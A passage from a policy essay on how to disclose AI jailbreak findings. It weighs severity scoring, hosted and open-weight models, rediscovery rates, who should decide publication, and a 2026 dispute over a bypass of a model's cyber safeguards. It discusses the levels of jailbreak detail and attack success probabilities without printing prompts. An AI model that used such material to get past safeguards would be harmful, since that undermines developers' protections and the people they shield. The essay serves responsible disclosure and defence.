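| Would misuse cause substantial harm? | Unlikely. Attackers can already find these bugs. | Yes. An attack could cut off power or water. |
| Would it put large populations at risk? | Unlikely, for the same reason. | Yes. Whole cities depend on these systems. |
| Does it take little or no additional information? | No. The attacker still has to turn a bug into an attack. | Yes, if the model's instructions are complete. |
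| Are countermeasures missing or inadequate? | No. The developer can block the jailbreak in days. | Mostly yes. The developer cannot change downloaded copies, and utilities may take years to replace old equipment. |
| Are the materials readily available? | Yes. An ordinary account is enough. | Yes, for anyone with a powerful enough computer. |
| Does it take little expertise? | No. Writing the attack takes skill. | Yes. The model supplies most of it. |
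| Could the harm come soon? | Only until the fix. | Yes, for as long as people keep copies. |

The bypass of the hosted model does not meet most of the conditions in the board's test, so the test gives no reason to withhold any of it. The testers can deal with the remaining risk through a short delay, telling the developer first and publishing once the fix is in place. They could then include even the exact prompts and outputs, because the outputs contain nothing new to attackers.

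The level 5 report on the open-weight model meets all seven conditions, so under the test, testers should not communicate it. A level 2 report on the same jailbreak might say that testers got expert-level help in 30 of 100 attempts. This report does not meet the third condition, because a reader who wanted that help would still have to find the technique. Testers should therefore apply the test to each level of detail, not just once to the whole finding. Here they could publish levels 1 and 2, which would warn utilities and organisations thinking of using the model, and give the technique only to vetted people who can act on it.

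Testers should judge the conditions on expertise and materials over the whole path from prompt to harm. Someone who copies a jailbreak prompt and receives instructions for a weapon may still lack the materials and practical skill to build one. If testers consider only how hard it is to paste the prompt, nearly every level 5 report will look dangerous.

Publishing a jailbreak may also add less danger when a model has open weights, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters and try to alter the model itself. A skilled attacker may not need the jailbreak, in which case publishing it mainly helps people who can run a model but not modify it. That could still be a large group. Before withholding a prompt, testers should find out how much harder the model is to misuse without that prompt.

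One of the board's opening questions is whether the information exposes a vulnerability. Every successful jailbreak exposes one, so the question doesn't help with AI safeguards.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores jailbreaks using some of the same questions as the board's test. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had concluded from the Fable 5 dispute that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

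| Axis | What it measures | Narrow bypass of the hosted model | Expert-level bypass of the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero or close to it | The maximum of 4 |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target, task or attack it works on | Low, because it covers one type of bug | High, if it works on many kinds of control system |
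| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Low, because the attacker does most of the work | High, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software, combines with other known jailbreaks to create a bigger risk, or has no near-term fix. The last reason would probably apply to the open-weight model.

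A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability once it is public, so publishing it raises its severity rating even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. A confidential jailbreak may score low partly because it is confidential, and a tester who publishes it because the score is low will raise that score. A tester who uses the score to decide whether to publish should therefore calculate it twice, once assuming the technique stays private and once assuming everyone has it, and compare the two.

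Even a small difference can matter for a severe jailbreak, because the levels are roughly exponential. Anthropic says only that each level is "several times" as serious as the one below it. If the factor were five, publication that moved a jailbreak from CJS-1 to CJS-2 would raise the risk from 1 unit to 5, an increase of 4, while a move from CJS-3 to CJS-4 would raise it from 25 units to 125, an increase of 100. CJS-4 is also the top of the scale, so if the confidential jailbreak of the open-weight model already has that rating, publishing the prompt would increase the danger without changing the level.

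Capability gain can fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it.

So a severity score needs a date, and testers who withhold a technique should rescore it periodically. Rescoring is especially useful for open-weight models. No repair will ever make the jailbreak in the example safe to publish, but the reason for secrecy may disappear once ordinary tools give the same help.

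NSABB treats the spread of technology in nearly the opposite way to Anthropic's scale. It told reviewers to take technology's "rapid evolution, proliferation, and dissemination" into account when they judge how easily someone could misuse a finding. As skills and equipment become more common, more people can act on a dangerous paper, which strengthens the case for restricting it. On Anthropic's scale, the case for restricting a jailbreak weakens as capable tools become more common, because the jailbreak adds less to what attackers already have. Both can be true of the same jailbreak. NSABB considers how dangerous the information would be in many people's hands, but the scale measures only what the jailbreak adds, so a capability can be harmful even when the scale puts the gain at zero.

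The scale also leaves unclear what counts as an existing tool. The earlier wording quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* includes "other, weaker AI models" in the comparison. If that includes what those models do only after someone jailbreaks them, one badly protected model lowers the score of every jailbreak found elsewhere. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Counting such models makes sense when deciding what to publish, because attackers can use them, but it would be unfair to let a developer cite a competitor's weak safeguards as proof that its own are good enough.

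### What a severity score leaves out

Anthropic's scale can help assess the risk of publishing a jailbreak, but it has no axis for the benefits. A jailbreak could score high and still be worth describing in some detail if many defenders need to know about it. The board's test covers benefits through its questions about who would use the information, for what and how soon. Anthropic's scale also covers only cyberattacks and has no separate axis for the number of people at risk.

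Software security has used a similar score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades, with mixed results. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random, because the score does not measure whether anyone is attacking the flaw. The US government has since stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The blog also notes that the same jailbreak matters much more in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Its writer helped found a rival scoring project, but the point about context is sound. Before publishing, a tester should consider where organisations have installed the model as well as what the model says.

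*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system in November 2026, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The details of the July draft may therefore not last. But scores will still depend on publication and on other tools under any scale that measures how easily attackers can get a technique and what they gain from it.

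### Hosted models can be repaired and copies cannot be recalled

No one can change every copy of a flu virus overnight. The board suggested that researchers might delay publishing a finding until countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs were ready and widely available, which could take years. Repairing a hosted model such as Claude Fable 5 may take only weeks. According to Resilient Cyber, a US government testing centre independently confirmed Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Fable 5 repair.

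Even a 99% block rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. The developer can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier, but testers should still check that a fix also stops repeated and reworded attempts before they publish the technique.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Osterholm warned during the H5N1 dispute that nobody could take back published details, and the same is true of a released open-weight model. The open-weight case is therefore much more like H5N1 than the hosted case is, and the board's test fits it better.

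Whether a model can be downloaded also affects who should get the withheld details. If it can, telling only the developer protects only the people who switch to the next version. The remaining countermeasures lie outside the model, so the people who defend the likely targets also need to know. In the example, utilities could disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet or watch for the kind of attack the model describes. To do that, they would need to see some of the harmful outputs, but they would have little use for the prompt.

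The withheld report on the open-weight model could be published once the utilities have dealt with the weaknesses it describes, or once its capability gain has fallen to zero. Either might take years, and someone would have to check whether it had happened. This is worse than an embargo with a fixed end, but better than secrecy with no condition for release.

### Weaknesses that several developers share

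The board reviewed papers about particular viruses, and a vaccine that worked against one of those strains would have worked in every country. A repair to one AI model, however, doesn't protect the others, so if a technique works on five models, publishing it after the first is repaired leaves four exposed.

Anthropic's July draft does not deal with this well, because its breadth axis counts the tasks a jailbreak works on but not the models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score that counts both the models and the companies affected, on the grounds that a tactic that works on ten models is far more dangerous than one that works on a single model. These counts help in deciding when to publish, and testers can usually collect them by trying the technique on other models before they report it.

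Suppose a technique works on both a hosted model and an open-weight one. The developer of the hosted model blocks it within days and tells the tester that publication is now safe. That is true for the hosted model, but anyone with a copy of the open-weight model can still use the technique, so the tester should apply the board's test to whichever affected model is hardest to repair. If that model is much less capable, publication may do little harm, so the tester also has to check what the jailbreak gets out of each model.

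If the tester waits for every affected developer to fix its model, the slowest one could delay publication indefinitely. A common deadline would be better, with the technique withheld longer only if an unrepaired model gives seriously dangerous help. Even then, the tester could publish levels 1 and 2 at the deadline and name the developers that had not fixed their models.

Unlike the flu researchers of 2012, AI companies have a channel for sharing details selectively, the information-sharing agreement of March 2025 listed among the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Some developers outside the forum could strengthen weak safeguards without seeing the details of a new jailbreak, by adopting the minimum standard that came with FAR.AI's leaderboard, which consists entirely of defences other developers already use.

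### How soon other testers find the same thing

Far more people look for jailbreaks than could have done Fouchier's or Kawaoka's experiments, which few laboratories were equipped to do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and 19 public competitions. The search is also now partly automated. In February 2026 the UK's AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

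New jailbreaks will probably keep turning up. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish whether finding a prompt that gets through takes an hour or a year, which is the important question for a decision about secrecy. CNAS also expects jailbreaks to persist, but thinks good defences can make them very hard to find.

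Current safeguards vary considerably. In November 2026 Gray Swan estimated that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on the first model and in 12 on the second. But a real attacker's attempts resemble each other, so a weak attacker might fail every time and a skilled one might succeed quickly.

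Frequent rediscovery weakens the case for long secrecy, because withholding a technique protects people only until someone else finds it. It also slightly weakens the case for publishing exact prompts. If a model has hundreds of working jailbreaks, outside defenders learn less about its overall safety from seeing one of them than from a good estimate of how many there are and how much effort they take to find.

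Developers could measure rediscovery from their own private reports. Suppose two teams search the same model separately and each finds 20 universal jailbreaks, five of which both teams found. The second team has then rediscovered a quarter of the first team's findings. The mark-and-recapture formula that biologists use to estimate fish populations gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 80 jailbreaks. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If most of the overlap appeared within a month, a year's embargo on the easy jailbreaks would achieve little. A jailbreak that nobody else had found after six months would be a better candidate for a longer embargo.

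A jailbreak that several expert teams can find may still be out of reach for an amateur, so frequent rediscovery does not justify publishing every detail about it.

### Whether AI can fill in what a report leaves out

The board's third condition concerns how much more information someone would need to misuse a finding. In 2012, readers had to get that information from their own knowledge, a colleague or the library, but a capable AI model can now supply some of it.

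Fang and colleagues showed that a model can recover a technique from a detailed description, but they did not show that it can do so from a success rate or from one sentence about the general weakness. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 has therefore become a much less reliable protection, but there is not yet good evidence that the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is unreliable.

The board advised considering how quickly technology spreads. Its members were thinking of laboratory methods, but the advice also covers this problem. Authors who redact a report should ask what a reader could do with the best AI tools available to the public. The trial suggested earlier, in which skilled testers search for a jailbreak with and without the draft report, should let both groups use those tools. Otherwise, a report may pass the trial even though an ordinary reader with an AI assistant could fill in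 the missing details.

A redaction can also become weaker after publication, because readers will have better models next year to help them reconstruct what was removed. This hardly matters for a hosted model that the developer has already repaired, since the technique no longer works there. For an open-weight model, or for dangerous instructions in an output, the omitted details may have to resist reconstruction for years. Reports on these cases should leave out the surrounding clues as well as the sensitive words, and should stop at level 2 more readily.

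## Who should decide what is published

Authors usually decide what to publish, because anyone with a working jailbreak can post it. But many authors lack the skills to judge how much a reader with AI tools could reconstruct from a redacted report. The decision could instead rest with the conference or journal that publishes the work, the developer of the affected model, the government, a board of experts, or an independent clearinghouse. A clearinghouse takes in reports about many companies' systems, passes them to the people who need them and coordinates publication.

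### What each candidate knows and wants

| Who decides | What they know | What they want | Speed | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | The technique and how hard it was to find, but often not which other models share the weakness | Credit, and sometimes customers | Immediate | An employer or a contract, if there is one |
| A conference or journal | Whether the methods are sound, but usually little about misuse | Notable papers | Weeks or months | Its readers |
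| The affected developer | Whether the fix works and who has tried the technique | A good reputation and no lawsuits | Days | Courts and regulators, to some extent |
| The government | Intelligence about attackers that others lack | Security, and political advantage | About a day for Fable 5, five months for the H5N1 papers | Courts and voters, if it gives its reasons |
| An expert board | The subject, from several angles | Partly what its funder wants | Weeks | Anyone who reads its reasons and votes, if it publishes them |
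| A clearinghouse | Patterns across many reports and companies | Continued cooperation from developers | Days, if it has enough staff | Whoever its rules name |

A model's developer has some of the best information about a jailbreak, but also the strongest interest in keeping it unpublished. If the model is hosted, only the developer can search the logs to see who has used the technique. The developer should have to supply that evidence, but someone else should decide what to publish.

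Journals and conferences can require changes before they accept a paper, but they can't stop a researcher who dislikes those changes from immediately posting the jailbreak elsewhere, such as on X. Casadevall said in 2014 that journals lacked the expertise to judge dangerous biology papers, and AI conferences may also lack the expertise to judge weapons advice.

Authors can make themselves more accountable by committing to rules before they find anything. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It warns developers in advance about the most serious weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, when a warning is likely to reduce harm, but it remains free to publish. It classes most other problems with safeguards as "behavioral flaws". Readers can check whether Transluce kept to its rules, although Transluce still decides which category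 a finding belongs in. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, requires its users to publish and follow such a policy.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a problem that arises when several people can each take the same step alone. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

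A harmful jailbreak can get published even if no researcher is reckless. Suppose ten researchers have each found the same jailbreak, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides honestly and independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to publish. The probability that all ten keep it private is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that somebody publishes. With twenty researchers, the chance is 88%. Whoever publishes will tend to be the person who most underestimated the danger.

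The same calculation applies to vetoes. If publishing a report would do more good than harm, but ten people must all agree and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks it is also 65%. Five parties with vetoes, such as the author, a journal, the developer, the government and an expert board, would still block 41% of the reports that ought to appear.

Bostrom and his co-authors advise people in this position to give weight to the others' views. Those people could talk to each other first, follow the majority, or at least ask why nobody else has acted. The table shows how much the number of required approvals matters when each of ten people has a 10% chance of error.

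| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance of publishing a report that should stay private | Chance of blocking a report that should appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

These figures assume people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Most people at the Geneva meeting on H5N1 were flu researchers with similar training and interests. If everyone on a panel shares a blind spot, a vote will not reveal it. Three reviewers from different fields may therefore do better than ten from the same field.

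Mistaken publication is also harder to undo than a mistaken veto, because nobody can take back a published prompt. A veto should expire after a fixed period unless whoever issued it renews it, and a different person should review each renewal. The approval required should depend on the level of detail, since wrongly releasing a success rate usually does much less harm than wrongly releasing a working prompt. One person's judgment is normally enough for levels 1 and 2, and no single party should be able to veto them permanently. Levels 4 and 5 should need a second approval from someone independent of both the author and the developer.

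Such publication rules bind only people who choose to follow them. Even a careful researcher rarely knows how many others have found the same jailbreak and kept quiet. A clearinghouse for unpublished findings could tell them, but the number would be hard to interpret. If six other teams kept quiet, the jailbreak may be more dangerous than the researcher thinks, but it is also unlikely to stay secret.

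### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading AI model because of a report that very few people had read. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

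Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

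Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its role is still partly unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. An official told Axios that the government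 did not regard less capable models as national security threats.

The government's position had some logic, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A small gap in them might have been the first sign of a larger one. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not say what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with it.

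Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the technique had only got requests of that kind past them. It also said that the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart and that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had found.

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who objects to NDAs, gave a third account. Anthropic had shown her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the model had done useful defensive work and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model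 worse for defenders. She was half right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique but also interferes with harmless coding requests, as she expected.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her, and the administration did not trust her. An unnamed source in an Axios report said officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" (cited by Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). Calling her that does not answer her technical argument, but it shows how easily one side can dismiss a reviewer the other side picked.

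About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. They could say from experience that other models found similar flaws, but not check what Amazon had shown.

Moussouris's post also described the technique more than two weeks before Anthropic announced its fix. The risk was small because both models were offline by then. But a confidential report had reached level 4 through one of its readers, although its authors had not published it.

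The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards.

The public evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris on severity. Resilient Cyber reported in a newsletter that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own. That account is second-hand, and the government may have had intelligence it could not publish. But the government has not publicly explained what Fable 5 gave an attacker that the other models did not.

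### What a public report would have changed

A public report would probably not have stopped the order of 12 June, which came about a day after Amazon's call. The officials also had access to more information than a level 2 or 3 report would have given them. They seem to have lacked an agreed way to judge the finding. Anthropic complained afterwards that governments had no standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and the Frontier Model Forum did not propose its severity scale until November, as Ferreira reports.

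A level 2 report could have changed the next 18 days. Its most useful facts would have been about the test design. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted, so the tests did not show that the jailbroken model could find unknown flaws in real software. Readers also needed to know how other models did on the same code.

If a report had stated, for example, that Fable 5 found 18 of 20 flaws after the bypass and an older model found 17 without one, readers would have seen that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. If the older model had found only three, the government's case would have looked much stronger. Neither report would have told anyone how to get past the safeguards. The 100 people who signed the letter could have argued about a result, and officials would have had to explain why they disagreed.

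If Amazon already had its comparison with other models when it called the White House, it could safely have published the most important fact in the dispute. If it ran the comparison later, the government acted before anyone had done that obvious test.

Level 3 would have added less. Naming the general weakness would have helped other developers whose models behaved the same way and let outsiders judge whether a fix would hurt defensive work. But on 11 June the jailbreak still worked on a model that anyone could use, so the weakness should not have been named until the model was fixed or suspended. From the night of 12 June, with both models offline, the risk of misuse of Fable 5 was little reason to withhold it.

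The dispute also complicates the case for telling only developers and governments, which is roughly what Amazon did. Confidentiality kept the technique out of the news for a few days but did not produce a calm or consistent decision. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. A universal jailbreak is normally much more serious than a narrow one, yet the model was still OpenAI's flagship in August. There may have been good reasons for treating the two companies differently, but outsiders had no published criteria to check them against.

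### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The idea of a clearinghouse for AI dangers is older than this dispute. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed one through which developers, US agencies and other companies would share early warnings about what new models could do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that deals specifically with jailbreaks. It would handle each report in four steps:

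1. It accepts reports from users and researchers all year round, checks who they are and has them sign a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists who can judge whether the model's answers are dangerous.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo long enough for a fix.
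4. When the embargo ends, it helps the researcher publish with credit and pays a bounty from a fund that the developers finance.

Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. They value it because no single vendor owns a flaw or can suppress it indefinitely. Cullen's note shows that CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks at least once. A new clearinghouse should avoid CERT/CC's old practices of waiting indefinitely for a patch and selling early warnings to subscribers.

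A clearinghouse would have improved the handling of Fable 5. Amazon could have sent its report to a body with no investment in Anthropic. That body could have tried the technique on other models, warned their developers, and given the government and Anthropic the same assessment. It could also have picked reviewers from a list that both sides had accepted before the dispute. However, the government could still have ignored its grade. The clearinghouse would also have had to grade the report within a day, so one that handles severe cyber jailbreaks needs staff on call at night and on weekends.

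The clearinghouse's independence would be hard to protect, because developers would help write the grading scale and pay the bounties, and it would need their cooperation to get anything fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main safeguard is to have it publish statistics on each model. Readers could see from these when a company was slow, but not whether the clearinghouse had graded it too leniently. An outside auditor could check the grading by regrading a random sample of old cases.

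### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source form released in July 2026, does a smaller part of the same job. It lets a researcher write one report about a flaw in an AI system and send it to many organisations. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had called for shared reporting tools and legal protection for researchers.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems before building their own. Only three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 questions on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE. Only the CERT and Google forms asked whether the researcher had already published the finding or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to set priorities.

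The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers wanted a short form and recipients wanted a lot of information, so FLARE-AI has six required questions and shows up to 30 in total, depending on the answers. When a report names a model, the system suggests developers, security agencies and databases to send it to. The researcher chooses among them or downloads the report without sending it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

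FLARE-AI mainly helps researchers who want to warn several companies but don't know whom to contact. It does not grade jailbreaks, set embargoes or decide what the public should see, so the report's author still decides what to publish.

Sending a report to more people also brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten recipients has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 10%. Researchers could reduce the risk by sending level 3 to everyone on the list and the exact prompts only to developers who confirm that their models are affected. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the routing system if it lacks proper access controls. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

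### The federal clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 controls, President Trump signed an order creating an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. The order covers flaws that AI finds in software and does not mention jailbreaks, which are flaws in the AI's own safeguards.

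The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The export controls were not based on that section, so they did not contradict it. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the controls amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a legal briefing from September, explains that Gold Eagle discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE, an existing Carnegie Mellon platform, and does not replace older disclosure programmes. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government had oversold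 Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle is not set up to receive jailbreak reports, although Anthropic has promised to take part in it. The government could widen its remit, and the link to Carnegie Mellon would help, since CERT/CC is based there too. But the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA manage Gold Eagle, so researchers outside the United States might hesitate to send it a jailbreak that also works as a hacking tool. After June, developers might also fear that a report would lead to another shutdown.

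### What operates now

The table shows the latest public information on each channel. It includes SAFE, an industry alliance's proposal for a confidential channel where companies would report AI security incidents. The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Channel | Does it handle jailbreaks? | Who decides what the public sees? | Status |
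|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Yes, in at least one case | CERT/CC, after coordinating with vendors | Running since 1988 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, from its members | The member companies | Running |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | The researcher | Working demo |
| Gold Eagle | Not under the June order | It discloses software flaws through VINCE | Running since July 2026 |
| SAFE | Possibly, as part of an incident | Not settled | Draft in August 2026 |
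| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Yes | The researcher, after an embargo | Proposal |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which built FLARE-AI's public site, calls it a "working demo" in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but developers do not have to act on them.

Accounts conflict on how much developers share with each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* states that member companies have shared vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories". Both may be accurate, because outsiders cannot see what members share inside the forum. A published yearly count of shared jailbreaks would settle the question without revealing any of them.

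A researcher who finds a jailbreak can now reach several developers at once and ask CERT/CC to coordinate. But nobody yet offers the independent grading that the Fable 5 dispute needed most.

### What the law lets developers redact

The main laws on AI transparency apply to developers' own documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and requires a report with each new frontier model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

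SB 53 does not assign anyone to check each redaction. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves the evidence. But someone must first suspect that a redaction is improper, and the public version may give them little reason to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol almost unredacted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including on redactions. The amendments also created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could become the first state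 body to examine redactions routinely, if it chooses to.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, redacted only where national security law requires it. Each report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is level 5 material. The public gets a summary at most, and companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore compare the two versions, but the code does not oblige it to say whether the cuts were fair. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

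| Rule | Grounds for redaction | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody outside the company as a matter of routine |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Not as a matter of routine, though the new office may ask |
| EU code of practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | The AI Office |

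Commercial secrecy appears in all three rows and needs the most checking, because a company could use it to remove an embarrassing success rate that would help no attacker. Regulators could limit this by requiring a separate label for each ground, so that readers know whether a missing passage was dangerous or only commercially valuable. *Policy Pulse* reports that Illinois has mandated safety audits of frontier AI, and an auditor who already has the full documents could also check the redactions with little extra work.

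None of these rules governs what an outside researcher may publish. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the disclosure project Disclose.io, found that ten American state bills on frontier AI regulate developers and offer no legal protection for AI-assisted security research. For a researcher in a bounty programme, the contract with the developer determines what can be published. California can therefore make a company describe what it has cut from its own safety report, but SB 53 does not require the company to disclose how many jailbreaks its NDAs prevent researchers from mentioning.
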